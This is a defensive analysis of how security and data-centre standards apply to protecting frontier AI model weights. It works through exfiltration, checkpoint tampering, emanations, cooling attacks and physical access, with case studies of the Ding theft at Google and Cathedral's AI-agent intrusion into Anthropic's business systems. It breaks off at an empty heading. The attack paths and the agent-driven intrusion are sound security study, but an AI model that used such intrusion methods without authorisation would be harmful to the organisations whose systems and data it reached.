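Computers give off electromagnetic signals as they work, and someone with the right equipment nearby can sometimes recover data from them. Annex A does not mention these signals, but ISO/IEC 27002, which gives guidance on the Annex A controls, advises organisations to protect equipment that processes confidential information against such leakage (7.8). It also suggests considering shielding for rooms (7.3) and for the cables of sensitive systems (7.12).

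These suggestions are brief and don't specify a permitted signal strength, a safe distance or a test. The guidance on cables also lists fibre-optic cable without explaining why. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence agency that publishes the Australian government's security manual, fibre produces no electromagnetic emanations and so offers the best protection against them. The servers and power lines still emit signals, so fibre solves only part of the problem.

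The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, offers more practical help with electromagnetic emanations. Its recommendation (ITU, 2011) refers to ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 and describes two approaches, reducing equipment emissions and shielding the site. It includes test methods for signals that travel along cables or through the air. ITU's *Guide for the application of electromagnetic security requirements* (2024) covers leakage together with lightning, interference and deliberate electromagnetic attacks. A developer can therefore use civilian documents to address emanations within an ISO/IEC 27001 system.

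Whether it has done so depends on its own risk assessment, and the evidence can be thin. *ISO 27001 Annex A Control 7.8*, a guide by the consultancy Advisera, lists electromagnetic shielding as a possible measure but says smaller companies can document the control in the Statement of Applicability alone. An auditor might accept an entry stating that the servers stand well inside the site boundary. Measurements at the boundary would be far better evidence, but few commercial auditors are likely to insist on them.

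It is hard to judge how serious this threat is to model weights. Tens of thousands of accelerators working at once would produce a confusing mixture of signals, and two terabytes is a lot to collect that way. An encryption key is much smaller, and an attacker who recovered one could use it to read a stolen encrypted disk.

### Tampering with checkpoints or training data

The developer can detect changes to a checkpoint by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The developer signs the hash when saving the checkpoint, then recomputes it before loading the file and checks that the two match. Annex A does not prescribe this procedure, but control 8.24 covers cryptography, and ISO/IEC recommends regular automated checks of the software and data on critical systems under 8.7. Control 8.32 requires a procedure for changes, and 8.4 restricts who can alter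 the training code.

An auditor would accept records showing that the software checked each checkpoint before resuming a run, along with a log of approved changes. The guidance on backups (8.13) also calls for restoration tests on a separate system, so the auditor might ask to see the results of the most recent test.

A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the developer computed the hash. If an intruder altered the weights in memory before the save, or planted misleading examples in a dataset before the developer received it, every later hash check would pass. Guo and Tomlinson therefore want operators to keep custody records that track data from its arrival to its effect on the weights. They add that traditional audits rely on snapshots, whereas a developer's data and models change continually and need automated logging. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor who visits once a year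 would see only a small part of a months-long run.

The guidance on recovery also conflicts with the guidance on deletion. If the developer discovers sabotage three weeks late, it needs a clean checkpoint that is more than three weeks old. But ISO/IEC advises organisations to delete obsolete versions and copies of sensitive information (8.10), because each one could be stolen. The standard doesn't specify how many old checkpoints to keep, so the developer has to decide.

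### The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis

The Foundation for American Innovation's survey of February 2026 considers similar threats, but covers SOC 2, the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices and several NIST documents, including SP 800-53 and the AI Risk Management Framework, as well as ISO/IEC 27001. It identifies the assumptions in each standard about a network's architecture, the points where security staff can enforce rules and the activity they can see. It then examines where those assumptions fail in a training cluster.

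The analysis assumes a data centre with one tenant and one owner, used only for training frontier models, and stays as neutral as possible between hardware suppliers. These limits keep the problem manageable, since other ownership models and uses would each raise further security questions, but they also make it a relatively easy case. The example facility does not fully fit these assumptions, because the developer leases the building and has to trust the operator's staff. Training across several sites fits them even less. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre so they can train one model together. Training data then leaves each building constantly, and a low limit on outgoing data would stop the run.

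The first of the six gaps concerns the direction of traffic. Engineers call traffic in and out of a data centre north-south, and traffic between its own machines east-west. Conventional defences concentrate on the perimeter, where a firewall can inspect the north-south traffic. During training, however, most traffic runs east-west. Each accelerator works out how the weights should change, and the accelerators then combine their results in an operation called all-reduce. This produces sudden bursts of data, and a delay on one link can hold up all the accelerators waiting for the result. The example facility's internet connection carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, while Yao and He measured about 390 between machines:

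390 ÷ 1.25 = 312

Inspecting that one internal path would therefore require a device about 300 times faster than one needed to inspect the whole internet connection. Segmentation, which divides a network into parts that can barely communicate, is also less useful because the accelerators training one model must exchange data. The perimeter remains important for preventing theft, since an attacker copying the weights over the network must eventually send them out. But a device there cannot detect an intruder moving between servers or altering the training run.

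The second gap is the management plane. Office computers are also centrally administered, but in a training cluster a compromise of the controllers, the scheduling software or the fabric's configuration can spread to every machine working on the model. Standards' general rules for administrator accounts do not fully reflect how much damage one such account could do.

Securing hardware, firmware and the supply chain is difficult for both technical and commercial reasons. Accelerators, network cards and switches all run firmware that the developer has to trust. Few companies make the AI-specific parts, so customers have less power to negotiate. ISO/IEC suggests that contracts include a right to audit the supplier and advance notice of changes (5.20), but a developer competing for scarce accelerators may struggle to get either.

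Checkpoints are a separate gap because each one is used for recovery but is also a portable copy of the model. Backup rules that encourage extra copies work well for payroll records, where the main concern is loss, but less well for model weights, because each extra copy is another that could be stolen. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that existing standards do not sufficiently cover access to checkpoint systems or the integrity of the data they store.

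Detection and response suffer from the volume of traffic and from the price of stopping. Suppose that the example facility has 40,000 accelerators and that each costs two dollars an hour to run:

40,000 × 24 hours × 2 dollars = 1,920,000 dollars a day

On these invented figures, shutting the cluster down would cost nearly two million dollars a day, so managers will want strong evidence before they do it. An intruder benefits from every hour they spend looking for that evidence.

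The last gap is in physical security and protection against emanations, the stray signals that equipment gives off. States are more likely than ordinary criminals to attack the systems that control power and cooling, or to collect emanations from outside. Foundation for American Innovation researchers conclude that current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against emanations outside classified settings. ISO/IEC 27002 offers some protection for power and cooling through control 7.11, under which organisations should keep that equipment on a separate network from the computers and connect it to the internet only when necessary.

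The survey's proposed overlays would record where the accelerator fabric and management network need substitute controls. Until a dedicated standard exists, the survey advises developers to treat checkpoint stores as highly privileged systems, isolate the management network, vet firmware suppliers and set rules for firmware updates. It also calls for a shared vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning, with a response plan for each that allows for slow recoveries and intruders who stay hidden for a long time.

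The developer could adopt nearly all of this within its ISO/IEC 27001 system. Incident plans, separate administration networks and restricted access to backups are familiar controls. The fabric is the exception, because the developer would first need a monitoring method that can keep up with it.

### Whether a flexible standard is enough

The main defence of ISO/IEC 27001 is that it starts from an organisation's risks and allows controls from any source, not only Annex A. The example developer could therefore add a two-person rule for exporting weights, signed checkpoints, firmware verification, emission tests and a cap on outgoing traffic, and its system would then address all six threats. An auditor can ask to see these controls working once the Statement of Applicability lists them as implemented.

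The ISO/IEC guidance on data leakage prevention (8.12) also covers espionage. It suggests misleading adversaries who gather intelligence, with false information or with honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers.

A comparison with a specialised list supports the defence. RAND, a US research organisation, has published controls specifically for model weights, and many have a close counterpart in the general guidance:

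| Control for model weights in RAND's list | Closest guidance from ISO/IEC |
|---|---|
| Store weights on secure servers, not local devices | Consider barring some information from users' devices altogether (8.1) |
| Restrict access according to a person's role | Grant privileged rights according to role and need (8.2) |
| Isolate the storage that holds weights | Isolate sensitive applications, data or systems (8.3) |
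| Verify weights with hashes and digital signatures | Run regular automated checks on software and data (8.7) |
| Back up weights and store them securely | Protect backups to the standard of the main site (8.13) |
| Use badges, guards and surveillance | Control entry and monitor the premises (7.2 and 7.4) |

The specialised list mainly adds the name of the asset and an explanation of why each control matters to it. This helps because a team working from general guidance might protect the customer database but overlook the checkpoint store. However, a competent developer could derive most of the list from its own risk assessment.

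The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises developers to draw on ISO 27001 and similar frameworks where they apply, but says they must combine conventional practices with others tailored to frontier AI.

Flexibility is less reassuring to anyone outside the company. In *ISO 27001 Compliance*, a guide for data centre operators and customers, Tozzi points out that certified operators need not reveal who audits them, how often, or which controls the auditors reviewed. Many certificates do name the auditing company, including Microsoft's and Lumen's, but the list of controls is much harder to obtain. A customer or government that sees only the certificates therefore cannot tell whether a developer added all the safeguards described above or none. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, developers also lack a consistent and proven basis for assessing controls,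 and have to improvise their own sets.

Publishing a full Statement of Applicability could show an attacker which safeguards are missing. ISO/IEC also advises organisations to keep the design of physical monitoring systems confidential (7.4), and notes that configuration templates may need protection (8.9). However, the developer could safely disclose whether its certificate covers the training cluster and whether an auditor has tested its limit on outgoing traffic. It could show the details to a government agency or a major customer under a confidentiality agreement.

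Even with disclosure, the developer would still decide how much risk is acceptable. If someone steals a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company, and ISO/IEC 27001 does not limit the risk that managers may accept on their behalf. RAND notes that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches raise doubts about self-regulation, but also warns that overly strict security rules could limit innovation and keep small firms out of the market. That warning applies most strongly to rules that cover every AI company. A minimum security standard only for facilities training frontier models would affect far fewer firms, most of which already spend enormous sums on their clusters.

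## Building standards: ISO/IEC 22237, EN 50600 and TIA-942

An organisation with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has to define a secure perimeter, but it decides how strong to make it. Building standards are more specific. They divide a data centre into areas, grade the protection of each one, and set requirements for walls, doors, power and cooling.

CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, publishes the EN 50600 series of data centre standards. ISO and IEC based their international series, ISO/IEC 22237, on it. According to TÜV NORD's *EN 50600 Data Center Standard* (2025), a guide from a German certification company, the international parts on general concepts, construction, power, cooling and security are final, while those on cabling and operation are still provisional technical specifications. EVS (2026), Estonia's standards body, lists a new edition of the general part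 of EN 50600 as valid from 1 September 2026, and CENELEC has circulated new drafts on power and cooling.

### Spaces and protection classes

The designer begins by dividing the site into spaces. CENELEC's *prEN 50600-1:2026* (2026), the draft of the new general part, lists more than a dozen kinds, including computer rooms, electrical rooms, control rooms, offices and loading bays. Another is the holding space, where staff keep equipment before it enters service or just after it leaves. At the example facility, a failed disk containing part of a checkpoint would stay there until staff destroyed it.

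The owner then analyses the risks and gives each space a Protection Class. A data centre as a whole has no single Protection Class, as CENELEC points out, so a customer has to ask about each room. Protection Classes have five separate scales, which cover unauthorised access, intrusion, fires that start inside, other internal events such as leaks, and external events such as floods. A room can therefore be in class 4 for access and class 2 for fire. The scale for external events has three classes and the others have four. TÜV NORD regrets that all five scales share the name Protection Class.

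Part 6 of the international series covers security and sets out the risk analysis (ISO/IEC, 2024). The organisation responsible for the assets considers their value, the likelihood of an attack, the threats and the site's vulnerabilities. Two points in this analysis suit model weights well. First, collecting data in one place can raise its classification, just as a full checkpoint is worth far more than a fragment of one. Second, the organisation must consider surreptitious attacks, in which the attacker tries to remain undetected, as well as forcible ones.

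After choosing its safeguards, the asset owner decides how to handle the remaining risk, with much the same options as under ISO/IEC 27001. This is more complicated in the example facility because the developer owns the weights and the operator owns the building. They need to agree on the classes before construction, since thickening a wall later is expensive.

### Access and intrusion

Jörg Schulz, a consultant who has served on committees for EN 50600, explains the four access classes in save.ch's *Standard-compliant planning of security systems in the data center*. Class 1 covers public or semi-public areas. Only authorised people may enter class 2, and fewer may enter classes 3 and 4. The areas are nested, so anyone walking from the street to a class 4 room has to pass several checks.

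Those checks also come in four levels. The first is simple identification. The second is authentication with one factor, such as a badge, and the third uses two, such as a badge and a fingerprint. The fourth adds a physical device, such as a lobby that admits one person at a time, so that an intruder cannot follow an employee in. Schulz criticises the European standard for covering access control systems in only half a page and for not linking its classes to the more detailed grades in other standards.

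None of these checks stops a dishonest employee who has permission to enter. ISO/IEC defines an authorised person as someone who has been assessed and then given access credentials, but the definition doesn't specify how thorough the assessment must be.

The intrusion classes rely on EN 1627, a European standard that grades doors, windows and similar elements by how long they resist a break-in. In its tests, an RC 2 element withstands simple hand tools for three minutes, and an RC 3 element withstands those tools and a crowbar for five minutes. According to save.ch, EN 50600 recommends RC 2 or its equivalent for the boundaries of classes 1 and 2. For classes 3 and 4, it requires RC 2 and recommends RC 3.

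CENELEC advises that barriers should delay an intruder for longer than guards need to stop them, and allows the designer to add up the delays from several barriers. Suppose that the example facility has a fence and an outer door equivalent to RC 2, and an RC 3 door to the data hall:

3 + 3 + 5 = 11 minutes

Guards who take eight minutes to respond would arrive in time if a sensor on the fence raised the alarm, but too late if the first sensor were on the data hall door, which would give them only five minutes. Well-equipped intruders would get through faster, because these grades cover only attacks with hand tools. The operator could choose the higher EN 1627 grades, which cover power tools, but EN 50600 does not require them even for class 4.

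### Fire, water and interference

Part 6 also covers fire compartments and barriers, detectors, alarms, fixed firefighting systems and portable extinguishers. Separating equipment with fire barriers limits the damage from sabotage as well as accidents. TÜV NORD certifies data centres against the criteria in its *Trusted Site Infrastructure* (2024). The strictest levels require construction that resists fire for 90 minutes, and require duplicate systems to be in different rooms, so an arsonist would have to attack two rooms to stop both.

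The classes for environmental events cover flooding, gas, dust, vibration and electromagnetic interference. Protection against interference is easy to confuse with protection against emanations, the signals that equipment gives off. TÜV NORD's criterion, for example, addresses outside signals that might disrupt the equipment. It keeps data centres away from transmitters and high-voltage lines, or requires shielding or proof of safety. It does not limit emanations, so a building can meet it and still leak data to a nearby receiver. Shielding can work in both directions, but only if the designer has chosen it for that purpose and someone has measured the result.

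### The example facility from fence to rack

The operator and developer could assign access classes like this:

| Area, from the outside in | Class | Who may enter | Entry check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor car park and gatehouse | 1 | Anyone with business at the site | Identification |
| Grounds inside the fence, offices, loading bay | 2 | Staff, and visitors with an escort | Badge |
| Rooms for power, cooling and incoming network cables | 3 | Technicians responsible for that equipment | Badge and fingerprint |
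| Data halls, checkpoint store, holding room for used disks | 4 | A short list of named people | Badge, fingerprint and one-person lobby |
| Racks inside the data halls | 4 | People with a repair ticket for that rack | Lock that opens only for the job |

Most of these choices are a matter of judgement. The main exceptions are the power and cooling rooms, which must be in class 3 or above under CENELEC's new drafts. The operator could save money by putting the data halls in class 3 as well. TÜV NORD interprets the European standard as requiring at least three of the four access classes, so a site may conform without any class 4 rooms.

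The holding room is in class 4 because its contents are as sensitive as those of the checkpoint store. Separate areas of the same class are called islands, and a draft of the European security part from SIST (2021), Slovenia's standards body, includes diagrams of islands and the connections between them. If the data hall and the holding room are islands separated by a class 2 corridor, a technician has to take failed disks out of the protected area to reach the holding room. The designer should therefore put the two rooms next to each other.

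An outside auditor can check all this, but the certificates vary. TÜV NORD warns that EN 50600 has no official evaluation scheme and that no body coordinates the auditors, so certification companies devise their own tests. TÜV NORD sells a criteria catalogue as a remedy, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the problem is real. Many requirements depend on the owner's risk analysis, and two auditors may reasonably disagree about what a risk requires.

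### TIA-942 ratings and Uptime tiers

Data centre operators rarely advertise Protection Classes and more often quote a rating from 1 to 4 for how well the site keeps running when something fails.

Three such scales are in common use. EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 have Availability Classes. Uptime Institute, a US-based company that advises and certifies data centres, has Tiers I to IV, which grade the layout of power and cooling. TIA-942 has Rated-1 to Rated-4, which also cover telecommunications and the building itself. Many people call these tiers too, although TIA dropped the word in 2014 by agreement with Uptime Institute. The scales differ in detail but have a similar structure:

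| Level | What happens when equipment fails or needs maintenance |
|---|---|
| 1 | There is one path for power and cooling, so a single failure can stop the computers |
| 2 | There are spare components, but still only one path |
| 3 | There is more than one path, so staff can maintain equipment without stopping the computers |
| 4 | A single failure anywhere in power or cooling does not stop the computers |

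Suppose that the example facility has achieved Tier IV. Sales material often equates this with 99.995 per cent availability, although Uptime Institute no longer includes such figures in its standard. A year has 8,760 hours, so the promise allows this much downtime:

8,760 × 0.00005 = 0.44 hours, or about 26 minutes a year

A thief could copy the weights out over the facility's internet connection in about the same time. The computers would keep running throughout, so the operator could lose the most valuable file in the building and still report no downtime for the year.

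High availability can make data theft easier. The general part of EN 50600 specifies several outside network connections and separate cable routes for Availability Class 4. These keep the site online if a digger cuts a cable, but each connection is another way for data to leave, so the developer has to limit and monitor outgoing traffic there. CENELEC's draft also defines physical security as a way to maintain availability. Part 6 of the ISO/IEC 22237 series is broader and includes the security of the data.

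TIA-942 covers some physical security. *Physical Security Frameworks for Data Centers*, an unsigned online comparison, says that the standard gives guidance on fences, distance from hazards, cameras and layers of access, and that it recommends one-person lobbies at higher ratings. However, the comparison describes uptime as the standard's core concept and recommends BICSI 002, a design guide from an American cabling association, for practical details such as camera positions and rack cages. A customer who sees only "Rated-4" on a brochure therefore learns much more about the generators than about who can open the racks.

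For a training facility, the highest rating may not be worth the money. Unlike a bank's payments, a training run can stop and resume from its last checkpoint. On the earlier invented figures, an hour's outage would cost 80,000 dollars, and the developer would also lose the work done since the last checkpoint and the time needed to restart. A complete second power path for such a site would cost far more than a few hours of lost computing. A developer could reasonably accept a lower continuity rating and spend some of the savings on guards and stronger doors, which would make the model's weights safer.

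### UK guidance that starts from hostile actors

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) is part of the security service MI5. Its *Data centre security for users further information* (2022) starts instead from the view that data centres are valuable targets for people who want to steal data or disrupt services. It advises operators to assume a cyber compromise is inevitable, and to prepare not only to prevent intrusions but also to detect them and limit the damage.

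A continuity rating does not cover every security question. NPSA asks customers to find out which country holds their data, since local laws may put it at risk, and to consider the security of suppliers. Customers also remain responsible for limiting who can reach their own network equipment in the data hall, however secure the rest of the building is. The developer in the example therefore could not leave the protection of its racks to the operator's guards.

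NPSA pays particular attention to meet-me rooms, where telecommunications companies connect their equipment and exchange traffic in a shared data centre. The example facility has only one tenant, but outside network companies still need a place to connect their cables, and their engineers will visit to maintain them. An engineer who tapped a cable there could copy traffic without entering a data hall. Encrypting the traffic would protect its contents, and separate locked cabinets for each company would limit the equipment any one engineer could reach.

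The guidance has no classes and no certificate, so an operator cannot prove that it complies, and a customer cannot easily compare two sites. It would work best as a way to identify threats for the risk analysis in ISO/IEC 22237. The developer could assume that a hostile state wants the model weights, work out how its agents might reach them, and choose the standard's classes accordingly.

### Cooling and power controls as targets

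Frontier training clusters increasingly use direct liquid cooling, in which pipes carry coolant to the chips. Such a system leaves little time to react if it stops working. Suppose that a rack gives off 100 kilowatts of heat and contains 50 litres of water, which keeps circulating but no longer loses heat outside the rack. Heating a litre of water by one degree takes about 4.18 kilojoules, so the temperature rises by:

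100 ÷ (50 × 4.18) = about 0.5 degrees a second

The water would be 20 degrees hotter in about 40 seconds. The metal parts would absorb some of the heat, and the machines should slow down or switch off before they are damaged, but the training run would stop. An attacker who controls the pumps or valves can therefore halt the run without access to the servers.

CENELEC's *prEN 50600-2-3:2026* (2026), the draft standard on cooling, requires all cooling equipment and its controls to be in Protection Class 3 or above. Where pipes run through less protected areas, the operator must monitor them for unauthorised access. Computer rooms need leak sensors unless the construction has already removed the risk. Each cooling device must be able to keep working on its own in a safe mode if the central control system fails.

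That last rule is less useful against an intruder than against a crash. A central control system that carries out a hostile command has not failed, and CENELEC permits staff to use it for manual adjustments, which an intruder with the right password could also make. For the two highest Availability Classes, the operator may rely on a redundant control system instead, but two identical controllers can share the same flaw. The EN 50600 series does not address the choice or configuration of software, so the developer needs other guidance, such as ISO/IEC's advice to keep the utilities on a separate network. Limits built into the pumps that no remote command could override would also help.

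Liquid cooling also makes it harder to divide responsibility between the two companies. A coolant distribution unit passes heat from the liquid in the racks to the building's cooling system. Under CENELEC's draft, a unit that serves several racks counts as part of the building, while one that serves a single rack counts as computer equipment. At the example facility, the operator would naturally be responsible for the multi-rack units and the developer for the single-rack ones. Since the series does not cover the selection of computer equipment, single-rack units may receive less scrutiny, even though both types contain controllers that someone could attack.

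Cooling units in the data hall also weaken the separation of staff. TÜV NORD's stricter levels require routes that keep building technicians out of the computer rooms, and extra measures where air-cooling equipment is not in a room of its own. With liquid cooling, much of the plumbing runs to the racks, so the operator's pipe fitters may need to work within arm's reach of the servers. They therefore belong on the short list of people allowed into class 4 areas.

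CENELEC's draft on power, *prEN 50600-2-2:2026* (2026), has similar rules. It puts the equipment in class 3 or above and requires devices that continue safely without central control. For the highest Availability Class, it requires enough distance between the two incoming supplies that one incident cannot damage both, and recommends at least 20 metres. It also advises against emergency power-off switches where regulations allow sites to omit them. Where a switch is necessary, the minimum protection is a liftable cover, which prevents accidents but would not delay a saboteur who had reached the switch.

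CENELEC also suggests that power measurements can reveal equipment connected without permission. This works for large loads that threaten the supply, but a hidden recording device might use only five watts. On a 100-kilowatt rack, that is 0.005 per cent of the load, which would be too little to distinguish from normal variation.

### Construction crews and replacement parts

CENELEC divides building a data centre into eleven phases, from strategy through design, contract and acceptance testing to operation. AI companies are in a hurry, so a developer may start training in the first hall while contractors are still building the third. The draft on power covers the electrical side of this overlap, requiring developers to plan for temporary power supplies during construction and to consider how the site will keep running while it adds capacity.

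Security is harder to add in stages. A device hidden in a wall or cable duct during construction will still be there when the hall becomes a class 4 space, which is a reason to check every electrician's background thoroughly even while the hall contains no secrets. Acceptance tests are unlikely to find a hidden transmitter, because they mainly show whether the power, cooling and alarms work, and the transmitter affects none of them. The developer would need to inspect cable routes before contractors close them, keep photographs, and search each hall again before the first servers arrive. A temporary wall and a separate entrance would keep construction workers away from halls already in use.

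Repairs then continue for as long as the site operates. If each of the example facility's 5,000 servers needed a new part twice a year, technicians would carry out:

5,000 × 2 ÷ 365 = about 27 repairs a day

For each repair, someone has to enter a class 4 room, bring in a new part and usually take an old one out. Building standards help by providing for spaces to store and test equipment and by grading the doors between them. But they focus on access to rooms, and much of the risk comes from the objects carried in and out, so the developer still needs the disk records that an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor would check. It also needs enough staff at the entrances, because a one-person lobby that delays 27 urgent repairs a day will tempt people to prop the door open.

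### Attacks on the building itself

An enemy that cannot steal the weights may try to destroy the facility. CENELEC tells owners to consider war, terrorism and attacks by staff or outsiders in their risk analysis, and lists explosions among the external events that a building may have to withstand. The level of protection depends on that analysis.

TÜV NORD's criteria are more specific. At the highest of its four levels, the data centre must be at least 250 metres from sites where explosives or pipelines could blow up, and must have a fenced open area with a barrier against vehicles. Parking is not allowed in the building or directly beside it. At the two highest levels, the data centre also cannot be next to a likely target, such as a building that someone might bomb.

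These are sensible precautions against accidents, car bombs and attacks on someone else. The siting rules are much less useful when the data centre is the target, because distance from a pipeline offers no protection against a drone or missile aimed at the roof. A private operator can strengthen a roof, spread equipment across several buildings and keep spare transformers, but it must rely on the government for air defence. It may also depend on a substation owned by the electricity company, which may be less well defended than the data centre because CENELEC's protection class for power supply equipment applies only to equipment the premises owner controls.

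If a building is destroyed, recovery depends on having a second site. CENELEC notes that several sites together may achieve the required availability as well as a single site, or better. For the example developer, a recent checkpoint stored in another region would preserve months of training, even if replacing the accelerators took a long time. The place where the checkpoint is stored would also need class 4 protection, even if it were only a small storage room.

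## Security breaches at AI companies and the controls they tested

The best-documented breaches at AI companies happened in offices and business software rather than in the data halls that building standards protect. A Google engineer copied files about data centre design, a start-up got into Anthropic's business systems, and someone hid a recording device in an OpenAI conference room. Earlier, a hacker had read OpenAI's internal messages. All four incidents tested ordinary security controls, but there is no public evidence that model weights were stolen in any of them.

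### Linwei Ding and Google's data centre files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The indictment groups the trade secrets into seven categories, none of which is model weights.

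To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors had to show that Google took reasonable measures to protect them. The indictment therefore describes the company's controls in unusual detail, and most have a counterpart in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001:

| Google's control | Closest ISO/IEC control | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| A system that monitored and logged certain data transfers | 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Ding copied text into a notes application and uploaded it as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection |
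| Logs of employees' file transfers | 8.15 Logging | Google found the uploads when it searched his history, long after they had ended |
| Access to sensitive files according to job | 8.3 Information access restriction | Ding's job entitled him to see confidential data centre information |
| Badges at doors, and cameras at most entrances | 7.2 Physical entry; 7.4 Physical security monitoring | A colleague scanned his badge while he was in China, and camera footage later exposed this |
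| An alarm if a badge and a login appear in different places | 8.16 Monitoring activities | A borrowed badge doesn't trigger it unless the account also logs in from elsewhere |
| Confidentiality agreements and training | 6.6 and 6.3 | Ding signed the agreement but never told Google about his two Chinese companies |

Google therefore had nearly all the controls that an auditor would look for. The leakage control failed partly because the files were so small. Suppose that each one took up a megabyte. Over the 346 days of uploads, that comes to:

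1,000 megabytes ÷ 346 days = about 3 megabytes a day

The hypothetical alarm described earlier for the example facility triggers at 50 gigabytes a day, over 16,000 times as much. ISO/IEC's guidance on leakage suggests that organisations consider restricting copy and paste. This would have been more useful against such small files, but it would inconvenience engineers who copy text all day.

Google was also slow to look for earlier uploads. On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files while in China. Google noticed, and on 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work. He also signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. Google suspended his access on 29 December, after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. It then searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after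 the first.

In its press release on the trial, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the U.S. Department of Justice adds that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement. Suspending his account would not have stopped the download, because the files were already in his personal storage. But a full search of the logs on 8 December would have given Google and the FBI three more weeks to act. The example developer could adopt a rule that any unauthorised upload leads to a search of everything the account has sent out.

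Ding's lawyers disputed that Google's controls were reasonable. They argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files and that the company's system of confidentiality labels was incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that they also said some documents had no confidentiality notice and patents had already revealed part of the information. The indictment, by contrast, describes the trade secrets as restricted to employees whose work related to them.

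The jury convicted Ding after three hours of deliberation. It evidently considered Google's measures reasonable, but that is a lower bar than stopping a determined insider. The size of the access list matters even if the law tolerates a long one. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would steal a file given the chance:

160,000 ÷ 10,000 = 16 potential thieves

With a list of 500 people, the expected number would be 0.05. The ISO/IEC 27001 controls for classifying and labelling information (5.12 and 5.13) make a short list possible, since software can't restrict sensitive files that nobody has marked as sensitive.

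### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the evidence merely suggested that Ding had later "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

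The theft convictions stood. Chhabria had already found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The defence argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, less one day. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for the conduct. Ding must also pay more than 189,000 dollars in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts his fine at 25,000 dollars, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at 2,500. He is appealing, and the US State Department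 has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* observes that the August ruling neither vindicates Ding nor exonerates Google's security. The ruling also matters for risk assessments, because a developer that prepares separately for foreign agents and ordinary dishonest staff may apply weaker controls to the staff. Ding took designs of great interest to a state, but on the judge's reading of the evidence he was not working for one.

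### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up, got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software that Anthropic uses. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers first tried to break in themselves for a few days and failed. They then deployed AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salary information and staff messages. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report, adds that some of the messages were about Anthropic's advanced models.

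Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says the intruders did not reach source code, model weights, customers' messages or its models' answers.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral reported its findings through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it followed industry practice and kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have a commercial interest in the dispute, because Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to US federal agencies and Anthropic was preparing to go public.

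The most relevant controls are those on suppliers (5.19 to 5.22) and technical vulnerabilities (8.8). A contract can require a software vendor to fix a flaw quickly, but only once someone has found it. The bounty programme helped with finding flaws, and ISO/IEC's guidance on vulnerabilities recommends considering such programmes. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. Inc. Russia reports that he thinks Anthropic had a gap in how it handled outside vendors and could have done better, although he considers connections to other companies' applications a problem for the whole industry.

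Monitoring (8.16) worked in part. Anthropic says that it detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and shut off access the same day. It also took the affected services offline until the vendors confirmed their repairs, and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws. For business records, this is a respectable response. Weights would need a faster one. Suppose that an intruder reached the example facility's checkpoint store and the defenders took 12 hours to cut the connection. At 1.25 gigabytes a second, the intruder could send out:

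12 × 3,600 × 1.25 = 54,000 gigabytes

That is 27 copies of the two-terabyte model. With the cap on outgoing traffic described earlier, the intruder would have only about a quarter of one copy, and a same-day response would be fast enough.

The intrusion is weak evidence that the separation between Anthropic's business systems and its models held, because by Cathedral's account its researchers limited what they touched. A hostile intruder would have kept going, and might have used the staff messages to learn who administers the training systems and how they log in. The example developer should ask testers to start from a compromised sales or personnel system and try to reach the management plane, with permission to continue until something stops them.

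### The recording device at OpenAI

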